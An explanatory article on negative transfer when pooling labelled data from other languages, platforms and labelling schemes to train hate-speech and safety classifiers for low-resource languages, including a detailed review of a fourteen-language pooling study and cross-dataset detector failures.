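# Pooling data from other languages and domains to train safety classifiers: negative transfer and source screening

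## Safety classifiers, pooled training data and negative transfer

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not. Social media companies run these models on posts to find hate speech, threats and harassment. Chatbot developers run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and classifiers used this way are called guard models. The classifier usually gives each text a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the platform removes the text, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer. To score texts accurately, the classifier generally needs to be trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless.

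English has plenty of labelled examples for training safety classifiers, but low-resource languages, which have little text of any kind, have few or none. Developers who need a classifier for such a language therefore often add labelled data from other languages, other platforms or neighbouring topics. The extra data sometimes helps, but sometimes it makes the classifier worse in the target language than it would have been without it. Researchers call this negative transfer.

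### Why labels are scarce, and why it matters now

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, collected public datasets in fourteen languages for a hate speech experiment, and the amount of data varied widely by language. The English collection holds 360,494 posts, the Persian one 7,000 and the Malay one 5,014. The researchers wanted about 4,500 hateful posts from each language, but the collections for Hindi, Malay, Korean, Chinese and Persian had too few, even though none of these is a small language.

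Part of the reason is that most posts are harmless, so annotators have to read many to find the hateful ones, and they need to know the slang and local quarrels to recognise them. Money and institutions also matter. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish between shortages of text, of evaluation sets, and of research infrastructure and annotators. Bengali has roughly 230 million native speakers but still commonly counts as low-resource. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed centre on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general capability benchmarks. Researchers can evidently collect native data in these languages, but they have mostly done so for purposes other than safety.

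Research on language model safety is skewed in the same way. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from five years and found that the vast majority centred on English. It also examined 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) reviewed 43 papers on safety beyond English and counted 111 languages, but the datasets cover them unevenly. 89.7 percent of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced class, and 7.7 percent include one from the class with virtually no digital footprint.

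Platforms are automating more of their content moderation. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement and more on new AI systems. It said these systems could work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta hoped to replace more than 90 percent of review work for some content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Language models had by then taken over about half of human review requests, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

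How well this works outside English is in dispute, and *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both sides. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in other languages, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that on average its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance across all languages can improve while performance in a small language gets worse.

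Human review in small languages was often understaffed. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the civil society network APC, quotes a consultancy hired by Meta as saying that Facebook had two people to review Sinhala content before the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. The violence reportedly left three people dead and 232 homes destroyed. A working Sinhala classifier would have been useful, which raises the question of what data to train one on.

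### How labels in one language train a classifier for another

English labels can help train a classifier for Sinhala, even though the two languages share almost no words, because a multilingual encoder turns text in many languages into lists of numbers in a common space. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal et al., 2019) introduced XLM-R, a widely used encoder trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages. The training needs no labels. The developers hide some of the words in a passage, the network predicts them from the rest, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. All 100 languages share the same parameters and a vocabulary of 250,000 word fragments. Sentences with similar meanings in different languages tend to end up with similar numbers, although the procedure does not guarantee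 this for any particular pair.

The second step is fine-tuning, in which the developer adds a small classification layer on top of the encoder and trains both on labelled posts, for example in English. If the encoder places a Swahili threat near English threats in the common space, the layer gives it a similar score, even though the training data included no labelled Swahili posts. Conneau's group measured this kind of transfer with XNLI, a test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After training on English labels, XLM-R averaged 80.9 percent accuracy across the test's languages. The group did use some labelled validation examples in the other languages to choose among versions of the model, so the result did not depend on English labels alone. *Cross-lingual Inductive Transfer to Detect Offensive Language* (2020) applied the same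 encoder to offensive posts.

Languages already compete for a model's capacity during pretraining. Conneau and colleagues found that, with model size fixed, XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8 to 67.7 percent as they went from 7 languages to 100, which they called the curse of multilinguality. Widening the model reversed the loss at 30 languages but not at 100. More recently, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained *mmBERT* on over 1,800 languages, adding more than 1,700 of the low-resource ones only in the last phase of training. It clearly outperforms the previous generation of encoders on classification in both high- and low-resource languages. Developers now also fine-tune generative language models as classifiers. A better encoder helps labels transfer across languages, but labels from one place may still be wrong for another.

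### Pooling and the target-only baseline

The target is the language or domain in which the classifier has to work. A source is a dataset from another language or domain that the developer adds to improve performance on the target. Pooling means merging target and source data into one training set, and blind pooling means doing so without checking the sources first. The target-only baseline is a classifier trained with the same learning method on the target's data alone.

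The usual metric is macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of texts the classifier assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging there that it found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, here on a scale of 0 to 100. When harmful texts are rare, classifiers with similar accuracy can differ widely in macro-F1. Suppose 100 posts out of 1,000 are hateful. A classifier that labels every post harmless has an accuracy of 90 percent, but its F1 is 94.7 on harmless posts and 0 on hateful ones, for a macro-F1 of about 47. A classifier that finds 60 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones has an accuracy of 92 percent and a macro-F1 of about 78.

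### What counts as negative transfer

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces negative transfer back to 2005, when Rosenstein and colleagues found in experiments that transfer can hurt if the tasks are too dissimilar. For years the term was used loosely to mean that source data made things worse, without specifying the baseline. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) specified one.

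Let $P_T$ be the distribution of texts and labels in the target, and let the risk $R_{P_T}(h)$ be the average loss of a classifier $h$ on examples from it. Let $A$ be a learning algorithm, $S$ the source data and $T$ the target data. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R_{P_T}(A(S,T)) > R_{P_T}(A(\emptyset,T)),$$

that is, when the algorithm does worse on the target with the source than the same algorithm does without it. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. With macro-F1, where higher is better, the inequality turns round.

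The comparison isolates the effect of the source only if $A$ is the same on both sides. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing $A(S,T)$ with the best possible method that uses only target data, because the difference may then come from the method rather than the source. In an invented Malay example, a pooled XLM-R classifier has a macro-F1 of 72, and a different model trained only on Malay has 76. If XLM-R trained only on Malay gets 68, pooling gained four points, and the gap between 72 and 76 could be mistaken for negative transfer when the other model is just better. The opposite error, missing real negative transfer, is more dangerous. If the pooled classifier's 72 beats a published result of 70, its developers may be satisfied, although the same encoder trained on Malay alone would have reached 75.

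Under this definition, whether a source causes negative transfer depends on how much labelled target data is available. With no labelled target examples, the baseline is close to guessing, and almost any source improves on it. When labelled examples are abundant, even a source that differs slightly from the target can reduce performance. An algorithm can also use labelled target data to work out which parts of the source agree with the target.

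Measuring the gap also requires labelled target data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the baseline's error cannot be computed without it. A small test set only partly solves this problem. The Persian test set in the fourteen-language collection has 230 posts, so a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points. A test set of that size could easily miss a loss of a point or two from pooling, or show one when there is none.

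### Four causes

Wang's group attributes negative transfer to a divergence between the joint distributions of texts and labels in the source and target data. For safety classifiers, it helps to distinguish the types of divergence because their remedies differ.

A word that is a slur in one language may have a harmless cognate in another, and a swear word may express contempt for a group in one place and mere annoyance in another. If the encoder represents two such posts almost identically, the classification layer has to give them nearly the same score, and if the source data outweighs the target data, that score will follow the source label. Methods that force the network to represent source and target texts similarly can make this worse. Wang argues that a source example with no real counterpart in the target is still matched to some target example, which then takes on the source label.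 Bokaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which taboo and colloquial expressions specific to one language often failed to transfer.

Source and target data also differ in topic. The hostile posts that APC describes concern the Rohingya in Myanmar, caste in India and blasphemy accusations in Pakistan, and a dataset built around American politics will contain little of this. If topic were the only difference, the source data would be mostly useless rather than harmful, because a sufficiently flexible classifier could learn both subjects side by side. The harm comes from shortcuts the classifier learns from the source data. If nearly every source post that names a certain religious group attacks it, the classifier can learn to treat the name as the sign of hate, and will then flag that group's own ordinary conversation in the target data.

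Datasets also have explicitly conflicting labelling rules. Some distinguish hateful, offensive, abusive and hostile posts, while others use only two classes, and the boundaries differ between datasets. Bokaei and colleagues kept only the hate label and counted everything else as non-hate, so a crude personal insult became a negative example. Under a broader rule, the same insult would be a positive one. Krasnodębska and colleagues found schemes with between one and 44 categories, whose names and definitions vary so much that merging datasets is difficult. If two datasets give opposite labels to the same text, a better encoder does not help, and more source data makes the problem worse.

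The last cause is the difference in data volume between languages. Pooled together, the fourteen raw hate speech datasets hold about 625,000 posts, of which 58 percent are English and 0.8 percent are Malay. Training minimises the average loss over the pool, so the classifier can get every Malay post wrong with little effect on that average. This imbalance amplifies any disagreement between the English and Malay data that the other causes produce, but would do no harm if the two agreed in everything else.

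Unlike the rest, volume has a mechanical remedy, which is to change how often each language appears in training. The makers of XLM-R did this with unlabelled text, drawing each language at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousandth of the text of another then turns up about an eighth as often. A higher exponent favoured English and French in their tests, and a lower one favoured Swahili and Urdu. Labelling rules can sometimes be reconciled by hand, if the original categories are fine enough. For word use and topic there is no such repair that does not require knowing something about the target. (Zhang's survey also counts plain bad data among the factors, such as noisy source labels, which can hurt even when source and target are closely related.)

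### Noise against bias

Data from a source that differs from the target may still be useful when the target dataset is small, because small datasets give noisy estimates and a mildly wrong source may add less error than it removes. The simplest case is estimating a single mean, which Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) work out in full in *Data enriched linear regression*. Their motive was commercial, because Google had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and could get a much larger panel of volunteers.

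Suppose the target data are 100 measurements with variance 1, and we want their true mean. The average of the 100 has an expected squared error of 1/100, or 0.01. Now add 900 source measurements, also with variance 1, whose true mean is off by an unknown amount $d$. The average of all 1,000 has a variance of only 0.001. But nine tenths of the data pull it toward the wrong value, which gives it a bias of $0.9d$, and its expected squared error is

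$$0.001 + 0.81d^2.$$

Pooling helps if its error is below 0.01, the error from target data alone. This requires $d$ below about 0.105. At $d=0$, pooling cuts the error by a factor of ten. At $d=0.3$, the pooled error is about 0.074, more than seven times the target-only error.

For $n$ target points and $N$ source points the same algebra puts the break-even at

$$d^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}}.$$

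With the source held at 900 points, the break-even moves as follows.

| Target points | Squared error, target alone | Squared error, pooled, if d = 0.1 | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0105 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 | 0.105 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0056 | 0.060 |
| 1,600 | 0.0006 | 0.0017 | 0.042 |

The same source, with a gap of 0.1, cuts the error to about a quarter when the target has 25 data points, makes almost no difference at 100, and more than doubles the error at 400. These figures illustrate Wang's remark about target data, and they mean that a list of good and bad sources for a language goes out of date as people label more data in that language.

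A weighted average of the two means can be more accurate than either pooling the data or ignoring the source. Chen and colleagues give the best weight for the target mean when the gap $d$ is known. For 100 target points, 900 source points and a gap of 0.1, the weight is about 0.53 and the error drops to 0.0053, clearly lower than with either alternative. However large the source, it is worth at most $1/d^2$ extra target measurements, so with $d=0.1$ a million source points are worth no more than 100 from the target. Chen and colleagues call the benefit "a small sample phenomenon", since 100 extra points would double a target sample of 100 but add only one percent to a sample of 10,000.

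For a classifier, the counterpart of $d$ is the contrast, the difference between the best parameters for the source and those for the target. An informative source is one whose contrast is small enough for its data to help. An encoder has hundreds of millions of parameters, so we shouldn't expect the arithmetic for a single mean to carry over exactly, but there is the same trade-off between having more data and using data that are somewhat wrong for the target.

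In practice nobody knows the contrast. Source screening here means any procedure that uses data to decide which sources may influence the target model, for instance by penalising the contrast in a way that removes the influence of distant sources. The one-dimensional example shows why this is hard. The natural estimate of $d$ is the difference between the two sample means, and its standard error is $\sqrt{1/n+1/N}$, exactly the break-even gap. The decision is therefore closest for sources whose gap is the same size as the standard error of its estimate. With $d=0.15$, 100 target points and 900 source points, pooling nearly doubles the squared error compared with using the target data alone, yet a standard significance test at the five percent level detects the gap only about three times in ten.

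Chen and colleagues simulated this rule, pooling unless a test rejects equality, with 100 target and 1,000 source points. Among the methods that let the data decide, it had the highest worst-case error across gaps between source and target, although it recovered fastest once the gap became large. Methods that shift the weight gradually had lower worst-case error. None of the methods beat the target-only average at every gap, and Charles Stein proved long ago that none can when estimating a single mean. But for linear regression with at least five coefficients and enough data to estimate the noise, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable weighting has lower expected squared error than the target data alone, whatever the gap. The gain is largest when the gap is small.

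## Fourteen languages pooled for hate speech detection

Bokaei and colleagues trained the same model on each of fourteen languages alone, on all fourteen together, and on smaller groups of languages, then scored every version on the same test posts. Compared with training on each language alone, pooling all fourteen helped seven languages and hurt the other seven, four of them by 12 points or more.

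### The transfer matrix

The languages are English, French, German, Spanish, Turkish, Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Hindi, Bengali, Malay, Indonesian, Chinese and Korean, and most of the posts come from Twitter. The researchers cut the larger collections down to training sets of about 9,000 posts, half of them hateful, so that English would not look strong merely because it has the most data. The French training set has 7,483 posts. The five languages with too few hateful posts have smaller training sets, from 2,060 posts (Persian) to 4,950 (Chinese).

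The model is LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning ran for at most ten passes over the training data and stopped early if validation F1 did not improve for three passes. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds and averaged the scores.

Each of the fourteen classifiers then labelled the test posts of all fourteen languages, which gave a 14×14 grid of macro-F1 scores. Of these, 14 are for classifiers tested on their own language and 182 are for transfer between languages. The transfer scores vary widely. Training on Urdu gave 85 on Hindi, and training on English gave 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, but training on Chinese gave 42 on Spanish and 38 on Arabic. When half the test posts are hateful, random guessing scores about 50 and giving every post the same label scores about 33, so the Chinese classifier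 probably put most of the Arabic posts in one class.

Results also depended on which language in a pair was used for training. Training on Arabic gave 80 on Persian, but training on Persian gave only 63 on Arabic. Training on Indonesian gave 78 on Malay, while training on Malay gave 63 on Indonesian. The researchers attributed the weaker result from Malay to its small training set, and the same may be true of Persian.

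Five groups of languages stand out in the grid because their members transfer well to one another:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- French, Spanish, English and German

The researchers call these groups clusters. Urdu and Indonesian each belong to two, and Turkish belongs to none.

### Results by language

The study compares own-language training with three kinds of pooling. Full pooling merges all fourteen training sets, about 97,000 posts, and trains one classifier on them. Balanced pooling also uses every language but takes 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts from each. Cluster training merges only the training sets within a cluster. The table shows the macro-F1 scores, with the change from own-language training in brackets.

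| Language | Training posts | Own language | Full pooling | Balanced pooling | Cluster training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 (+5) | 92 (+2) | 96 (+6) |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 (+4) | 93 (+3) | 95 (+5) |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 (+3) | 87 (+2) | 90 (+5) |
| Turkish | 9,010 | 90 | 92 (+2) | 91 (+1) | 90 (0) |
| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 (+2) | 83 (+1) | 85 (+3) |
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 (+2) | 96 (0) | 97 (+1) |
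| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 (+2) | 94 (0) | 96 (+2) |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 (−3) | 76 (+1) | 78 (+3) |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 (−4) | 73 (−2) | 75 (0) |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 (−4) | 89 (−2) | 93 (+2) |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 (−12) | 81 (−4) | 90 (+5) |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 (−13) | 69 (−10) | 83 (+4) |
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 (−16) | 67 (−13) | 83 (+3) |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 (−16) | 63 (−15) | 80 (+2) |

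Full pooling lowers the average over the fourteen languages by only 3.4 points, from 85.0 to 81.6, but the average alone doesn't show how badly some languages fare. On Persian, the pooled classifier scores 64, no better than Gemma-4-4B-Instruct, a small Google language model that the researchers tested without fine-tuning.

The losses are striking because the pool includes the data that help. A classifier trained only on Indonesian posts scored 78 on Malay. The pooled classifier was trained on the same Indonesian posts, plus 3,403 Malay ones, and scored 62. Adding the other twelve languages more than cancelled the benefit of the Indonesian and Malay posts.

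Cluster training, by contrast, left no language worse off. It raised the scores of twelve languages and left Turkish and Korean where they were.

### Imbalance or mismatch

One possible explanation is that languages with large training sets outweigh those with small ones, since Persian makes up only about 2 percent of the full pool. Consistent with this, all five languages with small training sets performed worse with full pooling.

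Training set size does not explain Bengali's 13-point loss. Bengali, English and Arabic each make up about 9 percent of the pool, yet English gained 2 points and Arabic lost only 4.

Balanced pooling tests the imbalance explanation more directly, because every language supplies one fourteenth of the data. Hindi's loss shrinks from 12 points to 4, so imbalance may well have been its main problem. Malay recovers only one point. Persian still loses 13 points, although the balanced pool includes nearly all of its data and more than triples its share. Bengali still loses 10 points, but this result is harder to interpret because balancing discards more than three quarters of its posts, and the loss partly reflects having less Bengali data.

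The table also allows a sharper comparison for Persian, which the researchers do not make. The Persian cluster combines 2,060 Persian posts with about 9,000 each in Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, for a total of about 29,000. The balanced pool has 28,000 posts, of which 2,000 are Persian. The two sets are therefore almost the same size, and Persian makes up about 7 percent of each. But the classifier scored 83 on Persian after training on the cluster and 67 after training on the balanced pool. Nearly all of that 16-point difference must come from which other languages were included.

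The damage is still surprisingly large, since a model with eight billion parameters can easily tell Malay from German and could in principle learn a separate standard for each. The stopping rule may partly explain it. If the validation posts came from all the languages in the pool, training would have stopped when the average score peaked, which may not be when the Malay score peaked. Differences between labelling schemes may also contribute, because the Bengali definition of hate covers dehumanising a single person, while most of the others concern attacks on people as members of a group.

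### Where the text and the tables disagree

The paper's text and tables do not always match. According to the text, cluster training brings an average gain of 5.62 points, but the fourteen entries in the table average 2.9, and only Spanish gains more than 5. Balancing is described as giving most low-resource languages small gains. In the table, Chinese gains a point, while Persian, Malay, Bengali, Hindi and Korean all stay below their baselines. For full pooling, the reported average loss among lower-resource languages is 5.43 points, but the seven languages whose scores fell lost 9.7 points on average.

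A more serious problem is that the baseline may not always be the own-language score. For the four languages with the largest losses, the reported own-language score equals the score from training on a different language. Arabic training gave 80 on Persian, Urdu training gave 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, and Indonesian training gave 78 on Malay. According to the text, Arabic and Indonesian training both beat Persian's own, which cannot be true if Persian's own score is 80, since Indonesian training gave 79. An appendix table also lists different own-language scores for Hindi (80, not 85) and Bengali (70, not 79). Possibly the baseline row, labeled "Solo-Source TL" (for transfer learning), sometimes holds the best score from any single language. Measured against the appendix figures, full pooling would lower Hindi's score by 7 points and Bengali's by only 4.

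Replications with Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B remove most of this doubt. The researchers printed the complete matrices for both, so readers can check that the baselines are own-language scores. With Gemma-3, full pooling lowered scores by 14 points for Malay, 13 for Persian, and 10 each for Hindi and Bengali. With Gemma-4, it lowered them by 12 points each for Malay and Persian, and 9 each for Hindi and Bengali. Balanced pooling again helped Hindi most and Malay hardly at all. Cluster training again lowered no language's score, and its average gains were 2.4 points with Gemma-3 and 2.1 with Gemma-4. The negative transfer is therefore real, though its exact size in LLaMA-3 is uncertain.

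All three models used the same datasets, so the replications cannot show how other data in these languages would behave. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) pooled a different collection of sixteen datasets in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. It compared BERT, an older and much smaller encoder, fine-tuned on one language's datasets with BERT fine-tuned on all sixteen. With pooling, the English score stayed at 86.6, German rose from 71.9 to 74.4, and Spanish rose from 75.0 to 76.9. German and Spanish also gained in the fourteen-language study. The paper did not include a classifier trained on Vietnamese alone, so it is unclear whether Vietnamese, the only language from outside Europe, gained or lost.

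### Clusters chosen from test scores

Bokaei and colleagues picked the clusters by eye from the transfer matrix. The matrix scores come from the same test posts that they later used to measure how well cluster training worked. Choosing sources this way tends to inflate the result, because some sources will do well on those particular posts by chance. The researchers acknowledge this and call the cluster result confirmatory.

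Sampling error is unlikely to explain the clusters. With Gemma-3, for instance, training on Urdu gave a score of 82 on Hindi, while training on German gave 39. The gap is far larger than the sampling error of a 467-post test set. The gains over own-language training are much smaller. Persian gained 3 points on 230 test posts and Malay gained 2 points on 378, which is about the size of the sampling error. The standard deviations in the paper, all below one point, reflect only the random seeds, not the choice of test posts. No language lost points in any of the three models, which is reassuring, but the models were tested on the same posts, so the same sampling error would affect all three.

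The researchers also removed one language at a time from the training data of the three largest clusters and tested the classifier on the removed language. It matched or beat the own-language baseline in all eleven tests. With no Persian training data, the Persian cluster still scored 83 on Persian. This shows that the gains don't depend on the target language's own training data, but it does not resolve the selection problem. Each language's test scores were in the matrix used to draw the clusters, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that each language benefits from a cluster it did not help define.

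Some of these results are also surprisingly high. The classifier scored 93 on Arabic after training on Persian, Urdu and Indonesian, the same as when 9,005 Arabic posts were included. Persian alone gave 63, and no member of the cluster gave more than 71 in the Gemma matrices. Spanish, French and German together gave 96 on English, where French alone gave 78. These scores are hard to reconcile with the rest of the matrix and need independent replication before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, labelled target data would add almost nothing once the right sources are in place, which would be very good news for low-resource languages.

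The Hindi–Urdu–Bengali results suggest the opposite. Training on Urdu alone gave 79 on Bengali, but training on Urdu and Hindi together gave 73. Taken at face value, adding Hindi lowered the score by 6 points, even within a cluster.

### Language, time and dataset size as predictors

A transfer matrix requires labelled test posts in every target language, and a developer starting on a new language may have none. A way to predict good sources from facts already available would help. Bokaei and colleagues tested three such predictors on the 182 transfer scores using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

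- **Linguistic similarity** correlates with transfer at 0.46. The measure compares lists of features such as grammar and ancestry.
- **Temporal overlap** correlates at 0.35. It divides the period that two datasets share by the whole period they cover between them, leaving out datasets without dates.
- **Difference in dataset size** correlates at −0.19. It compares the numbers of hateful training posts on a logarithmic scale.

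A correlation of 0.46 means that linguistic similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. That makes it useful for shortlisting sources but too weak to decide which ones to trust. Persian has a similarity of 0.70 to both Turkish and Bengali, yet training on Persian gave scores of just 48 on Turkish and 43 on Bengali. All three measures are also symmetric, so they give the same prediction for Arabic to Persian as for Persian to Arabic, but the actual scores differ by 17 points.

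The English, Spanish, French and German datasets transfer well to one another. This could be because the languages are related or because the datasets all cover 2016 to 2023. The same group also compiled all four, and its methods may have contributed. Transfer also works well between the Arabic and Persian datasets, even though the Arabic posts date from 2016 to 2018 and the Persian ones from 2020 to 2022.

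Two other studies suggest that time matters. In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), native speakers labelled 10,000 Persian tweets, a thousand from each year between 2013 and 2022. Existing state-of-the-art models reached an F1 of 79 on them and did worse on the earlier years. *Hatevolution* (2025) found that language models' accuracy on English hate speech was unstable from 2017 to 2022. If a classifier does worse on older posts in its own language, an old dataset in another language is unlikely to be an ideal source.

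### Shared culture as a predictor

The idea that culture matters came from an earlier experiment on Persian. In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on equal amounts of English, Arabic or Indonesian data. Training on English gave an F1 of 57 on Persian hate speech, compared with 81 for Arabic and 86 for Indonesian. Arabic and Indonesian together gave 93, and adding Persian lowered this to 91. Indonesian is unrelated to Persian and uses a different script, so the researchers suggested that shared targets of hatred, especially in religion and politics, explained its success.

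Training on Persian alone gave only 62 in that experiment, but this isn't a fair baseline for the foreign data. The Persian model had to sort tweets into hate, violence, vulgarity and neutral, while the Arabic and Indonesian hate data had just two classes, which is an easier task. GPT-3.5, given two examples, scored 61 on hate with all the categories and 80 with two. The comparison between English, Arabic and Indonesian is fairer, and the later study found much the same ordering, with 56 for English, 80 for Arabic and 79 for Indonesian.

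In the fourteen-language study, the researchers also read posts that only certain classifiers got right. Training on Arabic and Urdu helped detect religious and political hatred in Persian, and training on Indonesian helped detect attacks on professions. Crude hatred transferred best. For example, a classifier trained on Persian recognised a French death wish that contained a racial slur. Allusions were harder to detect across languages. A classifier trained on Spanish caught open misogynist abuse in Chinese but missed a sexist remark about a Tang emperor's ruined reputation, which training on Korean helped to catch. The researchers present shared culture as a hypothesis, since they did not measure it and inspected only selected examples. Topic could explain some of these cases but not all, because the English and French datasets also contain religious and political hatred, yet they helped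 Persian less than Arabic or Urdu did.

Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues had already tried to measure culture in *Cultural Compass* (2023). They took nine offensive-language datasets from nine countries, including separate British and American ones, and fine-tuned XLM-R on each. Testing every classifier on the other eight datasets gave 72 transfer scores. They then trained a ranking model to predict the three best sources for each target. Its cultural inputs came from Hofstede's surveys, which score countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. For each dimension, the input was the source country's score divided by the target country's.

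Adding the cultural inputs improved the rankings for all three sets of linguistic features tested. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted top three matched the real one, the score rose from 47 to 51 for one set and from 52 to 70 for another. Cultural inputs alone scored 54, compared with 40 for typology (the structural features of languages) and 31 for geography. For parsing sentences, typology scored 58 and culture 34, which makes sense because grammar has little to do with what people find insulting.

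Nine targets are very few, and results differed greatly between them. Using the cultural inputs alone gave scores of 100 for Polish but 31 for Hindi and Korean. Treating a country as a single culture is also crude, as Zhou and colleagues admit. Their findings don't necessarily contradict the stronger results for linguistic similarity in the fourteen-language study. Apart from the two English datasets, their data included few closely related languages that could be identified using typology, whereas the later study has several. Neither study tested both cultural surveys and linguistic similarity on the same large set of hate speech data.

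### Interference between languages in pretraining

Other researchers have measured how languages affect one another before any fine-tuning, while a model learns from unlabelled text. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small two-layer encoders on each of 83 languages and on every pair of them. They define the interference that language $B$ causes in language $A$ as

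$$I_{A,B} = \frac{L_A - L_{A,B}}{L_A},$$

where $L_A$ is the loss on $A$ after training on $A$ alone and $L_{A,B}$ is the loss on $A$ after training on both. A negative value means that $B$ made the encoder worse at $A$. Every entry but one was negative; the exception was Bosnian, which gained slightly from Croatian. Part of this may be an effect of the design. All the encoders trained for the same number of steps, so the bilingual ones presumably saw less of each language.

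The matrix is asymmetric, like the one for hate speech. Languages that share a script interfered less with each other, but neither belonging to the same family nor having similar sentence embeddings (the numbers an encoder assigns to whole sentences) made a clear difference. Developers might otherwise use embedding similarity instead of training thousands of models. Low-resource languages both caused and received more interference.

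Alastruey and colleagues then trained full-sized encoders and tested them on classifying users' requests. Accuracy was 45.8 percent with Greek alone. It fell to an average of 42.7 percent when they added one low-interference language and 40.2 percent when they added one high-interference language. With four languages added, accuracy was 36.4 percent for the lower-interference group and 36.2 percent for the higher-interference group. The number of languages still mattered at that point, but the choice of languages hardly did, quite unlike in the hate speech results for Persian.

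*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured transfer between 38 languages in larger, generative models. Its transfer score accounts for a bilingual model doing only half its training on the target language. The score is zero if the model needs exactly twice as much text as a target-only model to reach the same loss, and positive if it needs less. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, and the others −0.39. Unlike the encoder study, *ATLAS* found that sharing a language family also helped. How much one language helped another barely predicted the reverse effect, with a correlation of −0.11 over all pairs. Adding languages also did less harm in larger models, so some interference comes from limited capacity. A classifier much larger than LLaMA-3-8B might therefore lose less from pooling, a possibility that Bokaei and colleagues leave open.

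The disagreement over language families is not unusual. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) notes that earlier studies often contradict each other and finds that the best measure of similarity depends on the task and on how the model represents its input.

Pretraining results may be of little help in choosing which labels to pool. Longpre and colleagues found that Urdu had strongly negative transfer in pretraining with all the other languages they considered, yet as a source of hate speech labels it gave the highest transfer score in the LLaMA-3 matrix, on Hindi. Script does not explain that score either, because the Urdu posts come from a dataset of Roman Urdu, which uses Latin letters, while Hindi and Bengali each have their own script.

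## Pooling datasets from different platforms, topics and labelling schemes

Source data can harm a classifier's performance even when it is in the same language as the target data. Two English datasets may come from different platforms, cover different topics and follow different labelling rules. Researchers showed in 2018 that hate speech detectors trained on one dataset often fail on another.

### Detectors tested on one another's datasets

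Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, reproduced published detectors and compared them on four English datasets. One covers personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and the other three cover Twitter posts with general hate speech, racism and sexism, and hatred of refugees and Muslims. They first retrained four kinds of model on each dataset, from logistic regression on character sequences to recurrent neural networks. When the training and test posts came from the same dataset, the choice of model hardly mattered. On Wikipedia comments, for example, all four scored between 85 and 87 macro-F1.

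They then applied detectors trained on their original datasets to the other three. No score exceeded 51. The lowest, 11, came from a network trained on general Twitter hate speech and tested on Wikipedia. About 12 percent of the Wikipedia comments are attacks, so a classifier that called every comment an attack would also score about 11.

Most of the detectors also misclassified crude language as hate. Four of the five tested correctly labelled only 23 to 40 percent of the tweets that annotators considered offensive but not hateful. The fifth correctly labelled 89 percent, but only because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40 percent of the words in these tweets were outside its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless posts.

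Newer encoders have the same problem. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (*Self-Train, Then Buy*, 2026) trained BERT on one of three English hate speech datasets and tested it on another, in all six combinations. The average AUC was 0.672. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

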